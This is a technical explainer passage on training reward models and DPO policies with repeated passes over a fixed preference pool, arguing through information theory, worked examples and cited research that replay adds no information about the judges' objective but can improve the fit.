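# Training repeatedly on a fixed set of recorded preferences: whether reuse adds evidence about the underlying objective

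## What a preference record is and what training does with it

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down what makes one answer better than another, so they train on comparisons. A judge reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Each stored judgement is a preference record, and a fixed collection of records is a preference pool. The best-known method of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions.

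Suppose a pool holds 10,000 records and training uses batches of 50. One developer trains on the pool once, which makes 200 adjustments to the model. Another trains on it five times, which processes 50,000 comparisons and makes 1,000 adjustments. The two models will differ, and the second may well be better. It is unclear whether the four extra passes supply more evidence about what the judges wanted, as if there had been 50,000 judgements, or only fit the model more closely to the original 10,000.

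### What one record holds

The usual theory treats a judgement as a noisy reading of something hidden. Behind the judge's choices stands a latent objective U, which gives every response y to a prompt x a value U(x, y) that nobody observes directly. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links this value to the recorded choice:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(U(x, A) − U(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

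If the two values are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The developer wants to know these probabilities, but a single record shows only the outcome of one choice.

Real judges are about as noisy as this suggests. OpenAI built InstructGPT with a team of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). If the gap between the two responses were the same in every pair and the contractors chose independently, each would pick the better response roughly 84% of the time. This conversion is rough because pairs vary in difficulty and some of the disagreement presumably comes from people who want different things.

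A record also leaves out a good deal. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response was only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some judges mark their choice on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but developers then discard everything except the direction. Records also can't determine a response's absolute reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged. Records therefore bear only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

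To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and every response appears in eight of them. A pool of 10,000 records built this way could come from fewer than 300 rankings, and the records from one ranking are strongly correlated.

### From records to a reward model to a policy

In the standard pipeline, the developer first fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y). Write y⁺ for the response the judge preferred and y⁻ for the other. The cross-entropy loss on one record is

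−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training lowers its average over the pool, D. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead, and it grows without limit as the model puts the pair more confidently in the wrong order.

The second stage trains the policy, meaning the model that writes the responses. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀, so the policy π maximises

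average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. No one judges responses during this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as

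h(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels whenever two responses to one prompt are compared. So h can take the place of r in the reward model's loss, and the DPO loss on one record is

−log σ(h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)).

The developer adjusts the policy directly to lower this average. The records and the preference model are the same as before, but there is one stage of fitting instead of two.

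An epoch, or pass, is one run through the whole pool, and replay is any further update on a record already used. Developers set some records aside and compute the loss on them to see whether a pass has helped. The usual sign of overfitting is that this held-out loss rises while the loss on the training records keeps falling. Held-out loss measures how well the model predicts further judgements from a particular source, which is narrower than closeness to U. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from four groups of labellers, and the models predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups.

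A large pool can also have poor coverage, meaning that the compared responses poorly represent those one would need to know about to find the best policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a small example with three possible responses, worth 1, 0 and 0. Their pool compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. That one record is the pool's only information about the third response, and it has a 27% chance of wrongly ranking the third above the first.

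Overoptimisation is a different failure from overfitting. The reward model only approximates U, and a policy that pushes its score high enough starts to exploit the model's errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect and found that picking the best of n sampled responses earns a true reward of about d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The true reward therefore rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls.

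In the two-stage pipeline, this can happen with the reward model frozen and no further pass over the pool. In DPO, however, each pass over the pool also optimises the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the law Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also describes DPO-style methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. So when a DPO run gets worse on its fifth pass, it takes some work to tell which of the two failures caused it.

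### Information in the pool and information in the model

The mutual information between U and D is the average amount by which knowing the pool reduces uncertainty about the objective:

I(U; D) = H(U) − H(U | D),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty. The trained model, with parameters θ, has a figure of its own, I(U; θ). A network that has processed half the pool once, in small steps, may have taken up only a little of what the records hold. This gives the case of the 10,000 records two separate questions. One is whether a second pass changes I(U; D), and the other is whether it changes I(U; θ). People who disagree about the value of extra epochs are sometimes just answering different ones.

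### Five ways of using the data more

"Getting more out of the preference data" can refer to at least five operations. They differ in what they change and in whether anyone outside the training loop makes a new judgement.

| Operation | Updates | Weights on records | Responses | Labels | Outside judge consulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a pass | New | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Reweighting records | New | New | Same | Same | No |
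| Relabelling with a model fitted to the pool | New | Same | Usually the same | New, from the fitted model | No |
| Sampling new responses and scoring them with that model | New | Same | New | New scores, from the fitted model | No |
| Obtaining a new outside judgement | New | Same | Old or new | New, from the judge | Yes |

**Repeating a pass** is the simplest form of reuse, but a record's effect still changes from one pass to the next. In DPO, the weight on a record's gradient is proportional to σ(h(x, y⁻) − h(x, y⁺)). This factor is one half when the policy equals π₀, and falls to about 0.05 once h is higher by 3 for the preferred response. Later passes therefore give more weight to the records that the model still gets wrong, although the developer has not chosen to favour them.

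**Reweighting** makes such a decision explicit by changing the loss. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes Weighted Preference Optimization, which gives more influence to pairs that fit the current policy better, in order to imitate training on fresh responses while keeping the old dataset. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead aim to find records where the judge's choice was reversed. They first fit ordinary DPO with every record at weight 1, then lower the weight of records that the fitted model clearly contradicts, refit, and repeat. A record at weight ½ no longer affects the policy, and one at weight 0 trains the policy as though the judge had picked the other response.

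The correction comes entirely from the fitted model's disagreement with the record, and Luo and colleagues calculate how far a single label can support it. Someone who knew that the true gap between two responses was 1, and who thought the label was as likely to have been reversed as not, would still be wrong 27% of the time about whether it had been reversed.

**Relabelling** explicitly changes the labels. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, each epoch updates the model with the data and then updates the data with the model, so a label of "A won" gradually becomes a probability. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) flips the labels on the 20% of records with the lowest preference strength. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) extends the idea to unlabelled pairs. A reward model fitted to the labelled pairs predicts the winner of each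 unlabelled one, and its high-confidence predictions are added to the next round of training. This brings in new text, but the labels on that text still come from a model fitted to the old labels.

**Sampling new responses** happens throughout the reinforcement-learning stage. "On-policy" data are responses drawn from the current policy, regardless of who judges them. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, stress that in the usual methods a reward model scores these responses, not a human. They also use "sample reuse" to mean making several updates on one freshly sampled response, rather than replaying preference records. The common algorithm PPO reuses samples in this sense, while the older REINFORCE does not. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, add that on-policy sampling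 cannot create information, even though the two-stage route often produces better policies than direct fitting.

**Obtaining a new judgement** means asking a person, or some other judge outside the loop. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting more comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. These responses are also on-policy, but someone has judged them. This is the slow and expensive option. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over about six weeks, and says much of the early data is likely to be discarded.

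### Whose objective the labels reflect

The judge in a preference record need not be human. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, but many pools contain no human judgements. Some rely on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and many take their labels from another language model. A chapter on synthetic data published by Manning offers the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and model-made data the reverse.

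Research on overoptimisation depends on labels made by a model, because experimenters cannot plot a true reward that they cannot observe. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher, and a tenth of these were held back for validation. Aouad and colleagues did the same with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and up to 300,000 pairs. In both experiments U is by construction the large model's score, which is why the curves can be so clean.

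Outside the laboratory, a model's label should be treated with some caution, because it is primarily evidence about the model's own standard. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model scored long answers too generously. Its 300,000 labels would then be very good evidence of its scoring rule, including the bonus for length. They would be evidence of what people want only to the extent that the model's standard matches theirs, and more labels from the same model cannot show how close that match is.

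## Why copies of a record carry no further information

A second pass over a preference pool D doesn't change I(U; D), the information the pool holds about the latent objective U, because the pool itself hasn't changed. The model's weights may well hold more information about U after two passes than after one, but they can't hold more than the pool and the starting weights together held before training.

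### The bound

Write W₀ for the starting weights and Wₜ for the weights after t passes. Training computes Wₜ from the pool, the starting weights and some random numbers, such as the order in which it shuffles the records. The random numbers have nothing to do with what the judges want. So for anyone who already has D and W₀, the trained weights reveal nothing further about U:

I(U; Wₜ | D, W₀) = 0.

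The rest follows from splitting one quantity, the information that D, W₀ and Wₜ jointly hold about U, in two ways:

I(U; D, W₀, Wₜ) = I(U; D, W₀) + I(U; Wₜ | D, W₀) = I(U; D, W₀)

I(U; D, W₀, Wₜ) = I(U; Wₜ) + I(U; D, W₀ | Wₜ) ≥ I(U; Wₜ).

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. Putting the two lines together gives

I(U; Wₜ) ≤ I(U; D, W₀), for every t.

This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that anything computed from a signal, with or without added randomness, carries no more information about the signal's source than the signal did. The proof does not depend on the loss, the optimiser or the number of passes. It does not assume the Bradley–Terry model either, so the result holds even if the judges are inconsistent. The result covers reweighting and relabelling with a fitted model as well as plain replay, and Swamy and colleagues rely on the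 same theorem when they say that on-policy sampling creates no information. The bound no longer applies when a new outside judgement is added, because U can then affect the weights other than through D or W₀.

The W₀ in the bound is easy to forget. A language model arrives at preference training after reading a great deal of human writing, some of it about what people like and dislike, so I(U; W₀) may be large. The total splits as

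I(U; D, W₀) = I(U; W₀) + I(U; D | W₀),

and the second term, what the pool adds for someone who already has the starting model, could be the smaller one. A fine-tuned model that seems to reflect people's wishes better than 10,000 records could explain is therefore no counterexample. Training can also lose information, if hard fitting to the pool overwrites something useful that W₀ contained.

### Why a second pass can still add to what the model holds

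The second pass reads the pool D again, so W₂ depends on D directly as well as through W₁, and the theorem does not determine which of I(U; W₁) and I(U; W₂) is larger. If the developer deleted the pool after the first pass, training would form the chain U → D → W₁ → W₂, and the second pass could only lose information about U.

Suppose ten judges independently compare responses A and B to one prompt x, and 7 of them prefer A. The hidden quantity is the gap δ = U(x, A) − U(x, B), and each judge prefers A with probability p = σ(δ). Assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the vote. Averaged over the possible votes, the ten judgements then carry 1.23 bits of information about δ.

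A crude model has a single weight w, its estimate of the gap, which starts at 0. On each pass, it compares σ(w) with the share of judgements that A won. It raises w if σ(w) is lower, lowers w if σ(w) is higher, and leaves w alone if the two are equal. The step is 1 on the first pass and halves on each later pass, whatever the size of the difference.

| Pass | Weight when A wins 7 | Win counts that lead to this weight | Average information about the gap (bits) |
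|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 to 10 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 or 7 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 7 | 1.17 |
| Many | 0.85 | 7 | 1.17 |
| Pool itself | – | 7 | 1.23 |

After the first pass, the weight shows only that A won more often than B. The second and third passes add information by narrowing down the number of wins. From the fourth pass on, the weight keeps moving towards a better estimate but gains no information about the judges. It still holds 0.06 bits less information than the pool because the steps add up to less than 2, which is too little for this model ever to distinguish nine wins from ten, or one from none.

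The result of each pass depends on the update rule. An ordinary gradient step of size 0.1, taken on all ten judgements at once in exact arithmetic, moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (7 − 5) = 0.2. Any other count would have produced a different weight, so the count can be recovered from the weight, and the model holds the full 1.23 bits after a single pass. Its prediction is still poor, since σ(0.2) is only 55%. Mutual information measures what could be extracted in principle, even if the model makes no use of it. It is hard to say from theory alone how much information real networks miss on a first pass, but a second pass may improve the fit partly because the first one stopped too early.

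### Ten judgements counted ten times

The pool sets a limit on precision as well as on bits. The log-likelihood of a gap δ, given 7 wins for A and 3 for B, is

ℓ(δ) = 7 log σ(δ) + 3 log σ(−δ).

The slope of the log-likelihood is 7 − 10σ(δ), which is zero when σ(δ) = 0.7. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the gap that makes the recorded votes most probable, is therefore ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The precision of this estimate depends on how sharply ℓ curves at its peak, a curvature called the Fisher information. For n independent judgements of one pair, it equals n·p(1 − p), here 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1. The standard error is one over its square root, or 0.69, so the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from −0.51 to 2.20. Zero lies well inside this interval. If the judges had no preference, one response or the other would still win at least 7 of the 10 votes about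 34% of the time.

Suppose an analyst now enters each record ten times and treats the result as 100 judgements. The log-likelihood becomes 10ℓ(δ), which peaks in the same place, so the estimate is still 0.85. The curvature is ten times greater, at 21, so the apparent standard error falls to 0.22. The interval shrinks to 0.42–1.27 and seems to rule out indifference among the judges.

Copying the votes does not make the estimate more precise. It is still the same function of the same ten votes, so it would vary just as much as before if the exercise were repeated with ten new judges. A 95% interval computed from the copied data would contain the true gap only about 46% of the time, under the usual normal approximation. The error comes from multiplying probabilities as if the copies were independent, when every later copy is certain to agree with the first.

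Ninety new judgements, unlike copies, could change the estimate. If A won 63 of them, the same 70% as before, the estimate would stay at 0.85 with a standard error of 0.22. Copying produced the same figures, but here they would be justified. If A instead won 45 of the 90, its total would be 52 out of 100. The estimate would drop to 0.08 with a standard error of 0.20, and the evidence for any preference would largely disappear. Copying the pool amounts to assuming that A would win exactly 63 of the next 90, whereas the first ten votes, starting from the uniform prior, predict about 60 wins with a standard deviation of 12.5.

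If a developer trains for five passes over 10,000 records and calculates an error bar as if there were 50,000 independent comparisons, the error bar would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Few people would make this mistake, but it is easier to make a milder version of it by treating the correlated pairs from a single ranking as independent judgements.

Ordinary training does not itself commit this error, because a network fitted by gradient descent reports no standard error. Copying every record also leaves the average loss unchanged, and so leaves its minimum in the same place. The danger is greater for methods that keep a running estimate of their own uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train reward models for control tasks with one such method, a Kalman filter. After each label the filter applies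 Bayes' rule,

new belief ∝ probability of the new label × old belief,

and it updates only on the newest record, because the old belief already accounts for the others. They compare it with an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. Each network in the ensemble trains on all the data collected so far. Both procedures are reasonable. The ensemble goes back to old records to improve its fit, whereas a Bayesian filter that processed an old record again would be counting it as new evidence. In the running example, the ten votes leave a belief about p with a standard deviation of 0.13. Feeding the same votes through Bayes' rule a second time would cut it to 0.10.

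### What one more judgement is worth

The value of a label can also be worked out before anyone supplies it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, do this in order to choose which comparison to ask about next. For an unseen label y, the expected gain in information about the gap is

H(y | D) − average of H(y | δ),

with the average taken over the gaps that remain plausible given D. The first term measures how uncertain the next label is. The second measures how much of that uncertainty would remain for someone who knew the gap exactly, because judges are noisy. Only the difference tells the learner anything about δ. Houlsby and colleagues look for questions on which the plausible settings of the model each make confident predictions but disagree with one another.

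With a uniform prior and 7 wins in 10, the belief about p is a Beta(8, 4) distribution, whose mean is two thirds. A label with probability two thirds has an entropy of 0.918 bits, while the label's entropy averaged over this distribution is 0.861 bits. An eleventh judgement therefore gives 0.057 bits of information about p on average, and about 94% of the uncertainty about its outcome is noise.

The same calculation gives zero for a replayed record. The label is already in D, so it is certain given D and the first term is zero. The second term is also zero, because learning the gap cannot make a known label uncertain. The formula assumes an unseen label, so applying it to an old record with the model's prediction of two thirds would wrongly give 0.057 bits again, and a similar false gain on every later pass.

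Even a new label adds little information on its own. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so it can supply at most one bit, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds that the gain should tend to fall as the reward becomes better known. In the running example, the first judgement supplies 0.28 bits and the eleventh 0.057. If A kept winning 70% of the time, the 101st would supply 0.007. Judgements 11 to 100 would still supply about 1.5 bits together, which is more than the first ten, while 90 replays of existing judgements would supply no information.

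Double counting also distorts this calculation. An analyst who entered the ten votes ten times would put the value of the next label at 0.007 bits, about an eighth of its true value, and might decide that asking another judge was a waste of money. Such errors matter more as developers rely on expected gain to choose which labels to buy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same quantity to choose comparisons, and Zhou and Biyik use it to choose queries for their neural reward models.

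### Statisticians who copy data on purpose

Data cloning is a respectable statistical technique that enters the same data many times. Picchini and Anderson (2015), in *Approximate maximum likelihood estimation using data-cloning ABC*, trace the idea to a 1993 paper by Robert and the name to work by Lele and colleagues in 2007. The technique is used for models whose likelihood is too difficult to maximise directly but for which a Bayesian sampling program will run. The statistician makes K copies of the data, treats them as identical results from K independent experiments, and runs the sampler. This raises the original likelihood to the power K. As K grows, the likelihood overwhelms the prior, and the samples gather around the maximum-likelihood estimate.

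The samples also cluster far too tightly. Their variance approaches 1/K times the correct variance, so the statistician multiplies it by K at the end, which multiplies the standard deviation by √K. Applying the method to p in the running example, again with a uniform prior, gives the following results.

| Copies of the ten votes | Mean of p | Raw standard deviation | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
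| 1 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.145 |

The mean rises from two thirds to the observed 70% as the prior loses its influence. The corrected standard deviation settles at √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145, which is the correct value for ten votes.

Sólymos (2010), in *dclone*, describes software for the method and states that the method's accuracy depends on the sample size, not on the number of copies. In one demonstration, he simulated counts at 50 sites from a model with one coefficient set to −0.9. With 20 copies of the data, the estimate was −1.08 and the uncorrected standard deviation was 0.073. The resulting 95% range, −1.23 to −0.94, missed the true value. The corrected standard deviation was 0.328, which puts −0.9 well within the range.

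Copying can help to find the peak of a likelihood. Son and Wang (2025), in *Particle Data Cloning for Complex Ordinary Differential Equations*, use it to suppress lower peaks where a search might get stuck. They also find that a large number of copies makes the surface so sharp that an ordinary sampler struggles to explore it. Picchini and Anderson recommend starting with few copies and adding more gradually for much the same reason. In both cases copying helps the search, but the statistician still has to correct the variance afterwards.

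Cloning a dataset, or repeating it many times, doesn't help estimate a parameter that the original data can't determine. Campbell and Lele (2013), in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, use this to test whether a parameter can be estimated. If the data determine the parameter, its variance shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. If many values fit equally well, the variance levels off above zero and the estimate depends on the prior. They fitted a model of nylon production with 500, 750 and 1,000 copies of the data and four different priors. The estimates of α and β differed with each prior, while those of the other four reaction parameters stayed the same.

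Preference pools routinely leave some questions open. Ten votes comparing responses A and B contain no information about a third response, C, and training on them repeatedly doesn't change that. The trained model's score for C comes from the starting weights and the way the network generalises, which act as the prior. A developer could look for such gaps by training from several different starting models and seeing where their scores disagree. This test would be suggestive at best, because similar starting models could agree for reasons unrelated to the records.

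### Labels that deserve more than one count

Raising a likelihood to a power does make sense in one situation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) studies "cold" posteriors, in which the analyst raises the likelihood to the power 1/T with T below 1 (some versions raise the prior to the same power). Setting T to 1/10 has the same effect on the likelihood as entering every record ten times. Researchers had found that cold posteriors often improved the predictions of Bayesian neural networks, which seems to conflict with the view that copying is a mistake.

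Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of sharpening the posterior to the reliability of the labels. With 100 possible classes and a flat prior over their probabilities, observing a label once justifies only about 2% confidence in it. That is far too low for a standard image benchmark, where nearly all the labels are correct, so sharpening the posterior expresses what the analyst already believed about the labels. With two responses and a flat prior, one vote justifies 67% confidence in the winner, and counting that vote ten times raises the figure to 92%. If judges hardly ever made mistakes, 92% would be more accurate.

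*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) offers another justification, based on how people assemble datasets. If they keep an image only when several labellers agree on it, one stored label represents several judgements, and the likelihood should reflect that. A preference record kept only because three judges agreed could likewise count three times, because three people judged it.

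Neither argument applies to replaying an ordinary pool. In both cases, the analyst knew something about how the labels were produced before making any copies, and that knowledge justifies the extra counts and determines how many are appropriate. The number of passes has no such connection to the judges' reliability. Preference labels are also much noisier than image labels, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors suggest, and Kapoor and colleagues report that sharpening helps less when labels are noisy.

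A more general defence of sharpening is that every real model is wrong in some respect, and a power other than 1 may partly compensate. This seems right, but to find out which power predicts best, the analyst has to test the candidates, usually on labels that the fit did not use.

### Information, performance and tuning

The bound limits information, but developers mostly care about how well the model performs, and a gain in one does not require a gain in the other. In the table of passes above, someone who only had to choose between A and B would pick A after the first pass, and the 0.44 bits added by the second and third passes would not change that choice. With the exact gradient step, the first pass captured all the information, but later passes still improved the prediction from 55% towards 70%. Proving a theorem is similarly useful, even though the theorem adds no information to its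 axioms in this sense.

The same gap appears in research on choosing queries. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), asking the question expected to give the most information about the reward did better than earlier methods on several measures. But this may be the wrong rule when the aim is something other than reducing uncertainty about the reward's parameters. For instance, learning exactly how bad the worst responses are is of little use for improving a policy that would never write them. So the bound doesn't imply that extra passes are useless, or that the model with the most information about U is the best.

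The proof also assumes that information about U enters training only through D and W₀, which is usually false in practice. Suppose a developer trains for eight passes, saves the model after each one, and asks a panel of users which of the eight they prefer. The final weights then depend on the panel's judgement as well as the pool. Choosing among the eight models by their scores on held-out records has the same effect, because those labels also come from outside the training pool. So does adjusting the learning rate or the penalty β until people like the results.

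One can say how much a choice like this might add. If the developer picks one of m saved models, the choice itself has at most m outcomes and so carries at most log₂ m bits, which gives

I(U; chosen weights) ≤ I(U; D, W₀) + log₂ m.

The panel's choice among eight models adds at most 3 bits of information. That is presumably small compared with what the 10,000 records contain, though it is more than twice what the ten votes on A and B contained. The choice can still matter a good deal in practice if one of the eight models is badly overfitted and the panel rejects it. Any such gain comes from the panel, not from the extra passes over the records.

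## What repeated passes do to the fitted reward

In the earlier example, seven of the ten judges preferred response A. Suppose we fit the gap by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood with a step of 0.01. The first pass moves the estimated gap from 0 to 0.01 × (7 − 5) = 0.02, which gives A a 50.5% chance of winning the next vote. After 100 passes the gap is 0.76. After about 300 it reaches the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.85, and the prediction is 70%. As with the earlier step of 0.1, the vote count can already be calculated from the gap after one pass, so all of the later improvement in the prediction comes from optimisation.

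In this tiny model, the extra passes only make up for a small step size, and a single step of size 0.424 would have reached 0.85. Large models can't take this shortcut because their inputs vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, and a step big enough for the low-variance directions overshoots in the high-variance ones. In least-squares regression, each step of size γ multiplies the remaining error in a direction with variance λ by 1 − γλ. The error nearly vanishes within ten steps if γλ is 0.5, but about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps if γλ is 0.0001.

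### Problems that one pass cannot finish

Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, worked out when this matters for least-squares regression by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model after each record or small batch. They describe a problem with two numbers, α and r. The variance in the m-th strongest direction is roughly m^(−α), so a larger α means the directions weaken faster. The value of r describes where the right answer lies, and when r is near zero, much of the answer is in weak directions.

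If r is at least (α − 1)/(2α), the problem is easy, and one pass over n records achieves the best possible error rate. Otherwise the problem is hard. One pass then gives an error of about n^(−2r), when the best possible rate is

n^(−2rα/(2rα + 1)).

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that, for some of the hard problems, SGD reaches the best rate if it makes about n^((α − 1 − 2rα)/(2rα + 1)) passes.

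With α = 3 and r = 1/4, for example, the error after one pass shrinks as n^(−0.5), the best rate is n^(−0.6), and the number of passes needed to reach it grows as n^0.2. Ignoring constants, 10,000 records call for about six passes and a million records for about 16. A single pass would need about 63,000 different records to match six passes over 10,000, so in this setting replay substitutes for new data up to a point. But the right number of passes over those 63,000 records would cut the error to a third of what six passes over 10,000 achieve. Further passes over the original 10,000 can't do this, because the number of records limits how far the error can fall.

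Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues warn that their formulas only bound the best number of passes, although their simulations followed the predicted pattern. Later work on linear regression broadly agrees. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that larger datasets can be reused for more passes, and *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) finds that repeated passes can lower test error when records are scarce, under certain power-law conditions. The second paper leaves logistic regression as an open problem. This gap matters for preference learning because Bradley–Terry reward models use a logistic loss.

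On some convex problems, a second pass can also make the error much worse. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) show this for losses with sharp corners in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. With a step size proportional to 1/√n, one pass over n examples achieves the optimal excess error, also of order 1/√n, but a second pass with the same step size can leave an error that does not shrink as n grows. This is a worst case, and they find that smooth losses overfit much more slowly. The logistic loss is smooth in the reward, so the result probably doesn't describe reward models directly, but it does rule out a general guarantee that a second pass is safe whenever the first one was.

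### What a second look at the same batch can find

In least squares, replay finishes a job that the first pass began. Neural networks can also learn things on a second pass that the first one did not visibly start on. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, give each input d random features drawn from a normal distribution. The label depends on only one combination of them, s, and the network has to find that hidden direction. In one example the label is

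y = s³ − 3s.

One experiment compared a network that got a fresh batch at every step with one that got the same batch each time. With 5,000 input dimensions and batches of 15,000 records, the network that reused its batch began to align with the hidden direction after two steps. The network that got fresh batches learned nothing, though it saw more data.

The first step moves the weights towards the average of y times the input. Along the hidden direction this average is E[(s³ − 3s)s] = 3 − 3 = 0, so the weights do not turn towards that direction. But each record also contributes to the update, which shifts the network's response to that record by an amount that depends on its label. When the record is used again, the gradient therefore contains the label multiplied by a function of the label. One of the resulting terms is y³, and the average of y³ times s is 324, so the gradient now has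 a component along the hidden direction. A fresh record can't produce this effect because the network's response to it doesn't yet depend on its label. Dandi and colleagues call the invisible first stage "hidden progress".

For some targets, no fixed number of passes over a batch of this size is enough to find the direction. One example is y = s⁴ − 6s² + 3. Here s and −s give the same label, so every function of the label averages to zero when multiplied by s.

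*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) extends the result from partial alignment to accurate prediction. Earlier guarantees for gradient training required a number of records that grew as a power of d, with a higher power for more complex polynomials. The paper's training procedure, which reuses batches, needs only about d records, apart from logarithmic factors. No method could succeed with many fewer, because the hidden direction has d unknown components.

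These are the best examples of a model learning something new from replay. The 15,000 records already contained enough information to locate the direction, but the single-pass procedure did not find it. It is unclear how often this happens in preference training. The theorems cover two-layer networks trained from scratch with squared loss, whereas a reward model starts with features learned from a vast amount of text and may have less need to discover directions. Dandi and colleagues also suggest that one pass over realistic data already involves some reuse, because similar records recur. This is clearly true of preference pools built from rankings, where a single pass shows the model each response several times.

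### Information that a limited learner can use

Someone could object that the usual definition of information is the wrong one here. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so an encrypted message counts as just as informative as the plain text. A trained network has limited computing power. If replay lets it predict judgements that it couldn't predict before, it seems unreasonable to say that it has gained no information.

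Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this objection a precise form. Let V be the set of predictors that a learner is able to use. The uncertainty that remains about Y after the learner sees X is the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y).

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the learner sees nothing. V must include the option of ignoring X. The usable information, or predictive V-information, is then the difference

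I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Computation can increase this quantity, which is why Xu and colleagues describe it as violating the data processing inequality. For example, decrypting a message raises it from almost nothing to a great deal for a reader who can't break the code.

The ten-vote example shows how the definition applies to replay. Let Y be the eleventh vote and X the model's weight w. Suppose the learner can either predict σ(w) or ignore w and predict a fixed probability. The figures below are averages over all possible results of the first ten votes, with a uniform prior over the judges' true probability and a step of 0.01.

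| Passes over the ten votes | Usable information about the next vote (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.222 |
| 10,000 | 0.139 |
| Ordinary mutual information between the ten votes and the next | 0.223 |

The first pass stores the vote count in a form that this learner can barely use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation carries high total information but little usable information. The next 99 passes make nearly all the information in the votes usable, but by 10,000 passes the usable information has fallen. If all ten votes went the same way, the weight keeps growing until the model is almost certain that the eleventh will too, even though the chance of it going the other way is still one in twelve.

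None of the figures exceeds 0.223, and this is no accident. V includes the fixed prediction of 50%, which is the best guess without any data, so H_V(Y | ∅) equals the ordinary entropy H(Y). No predictor does better than the true conditional probabilities, so H_V(Y | X) is at least H(Y | X). Subtracting gives

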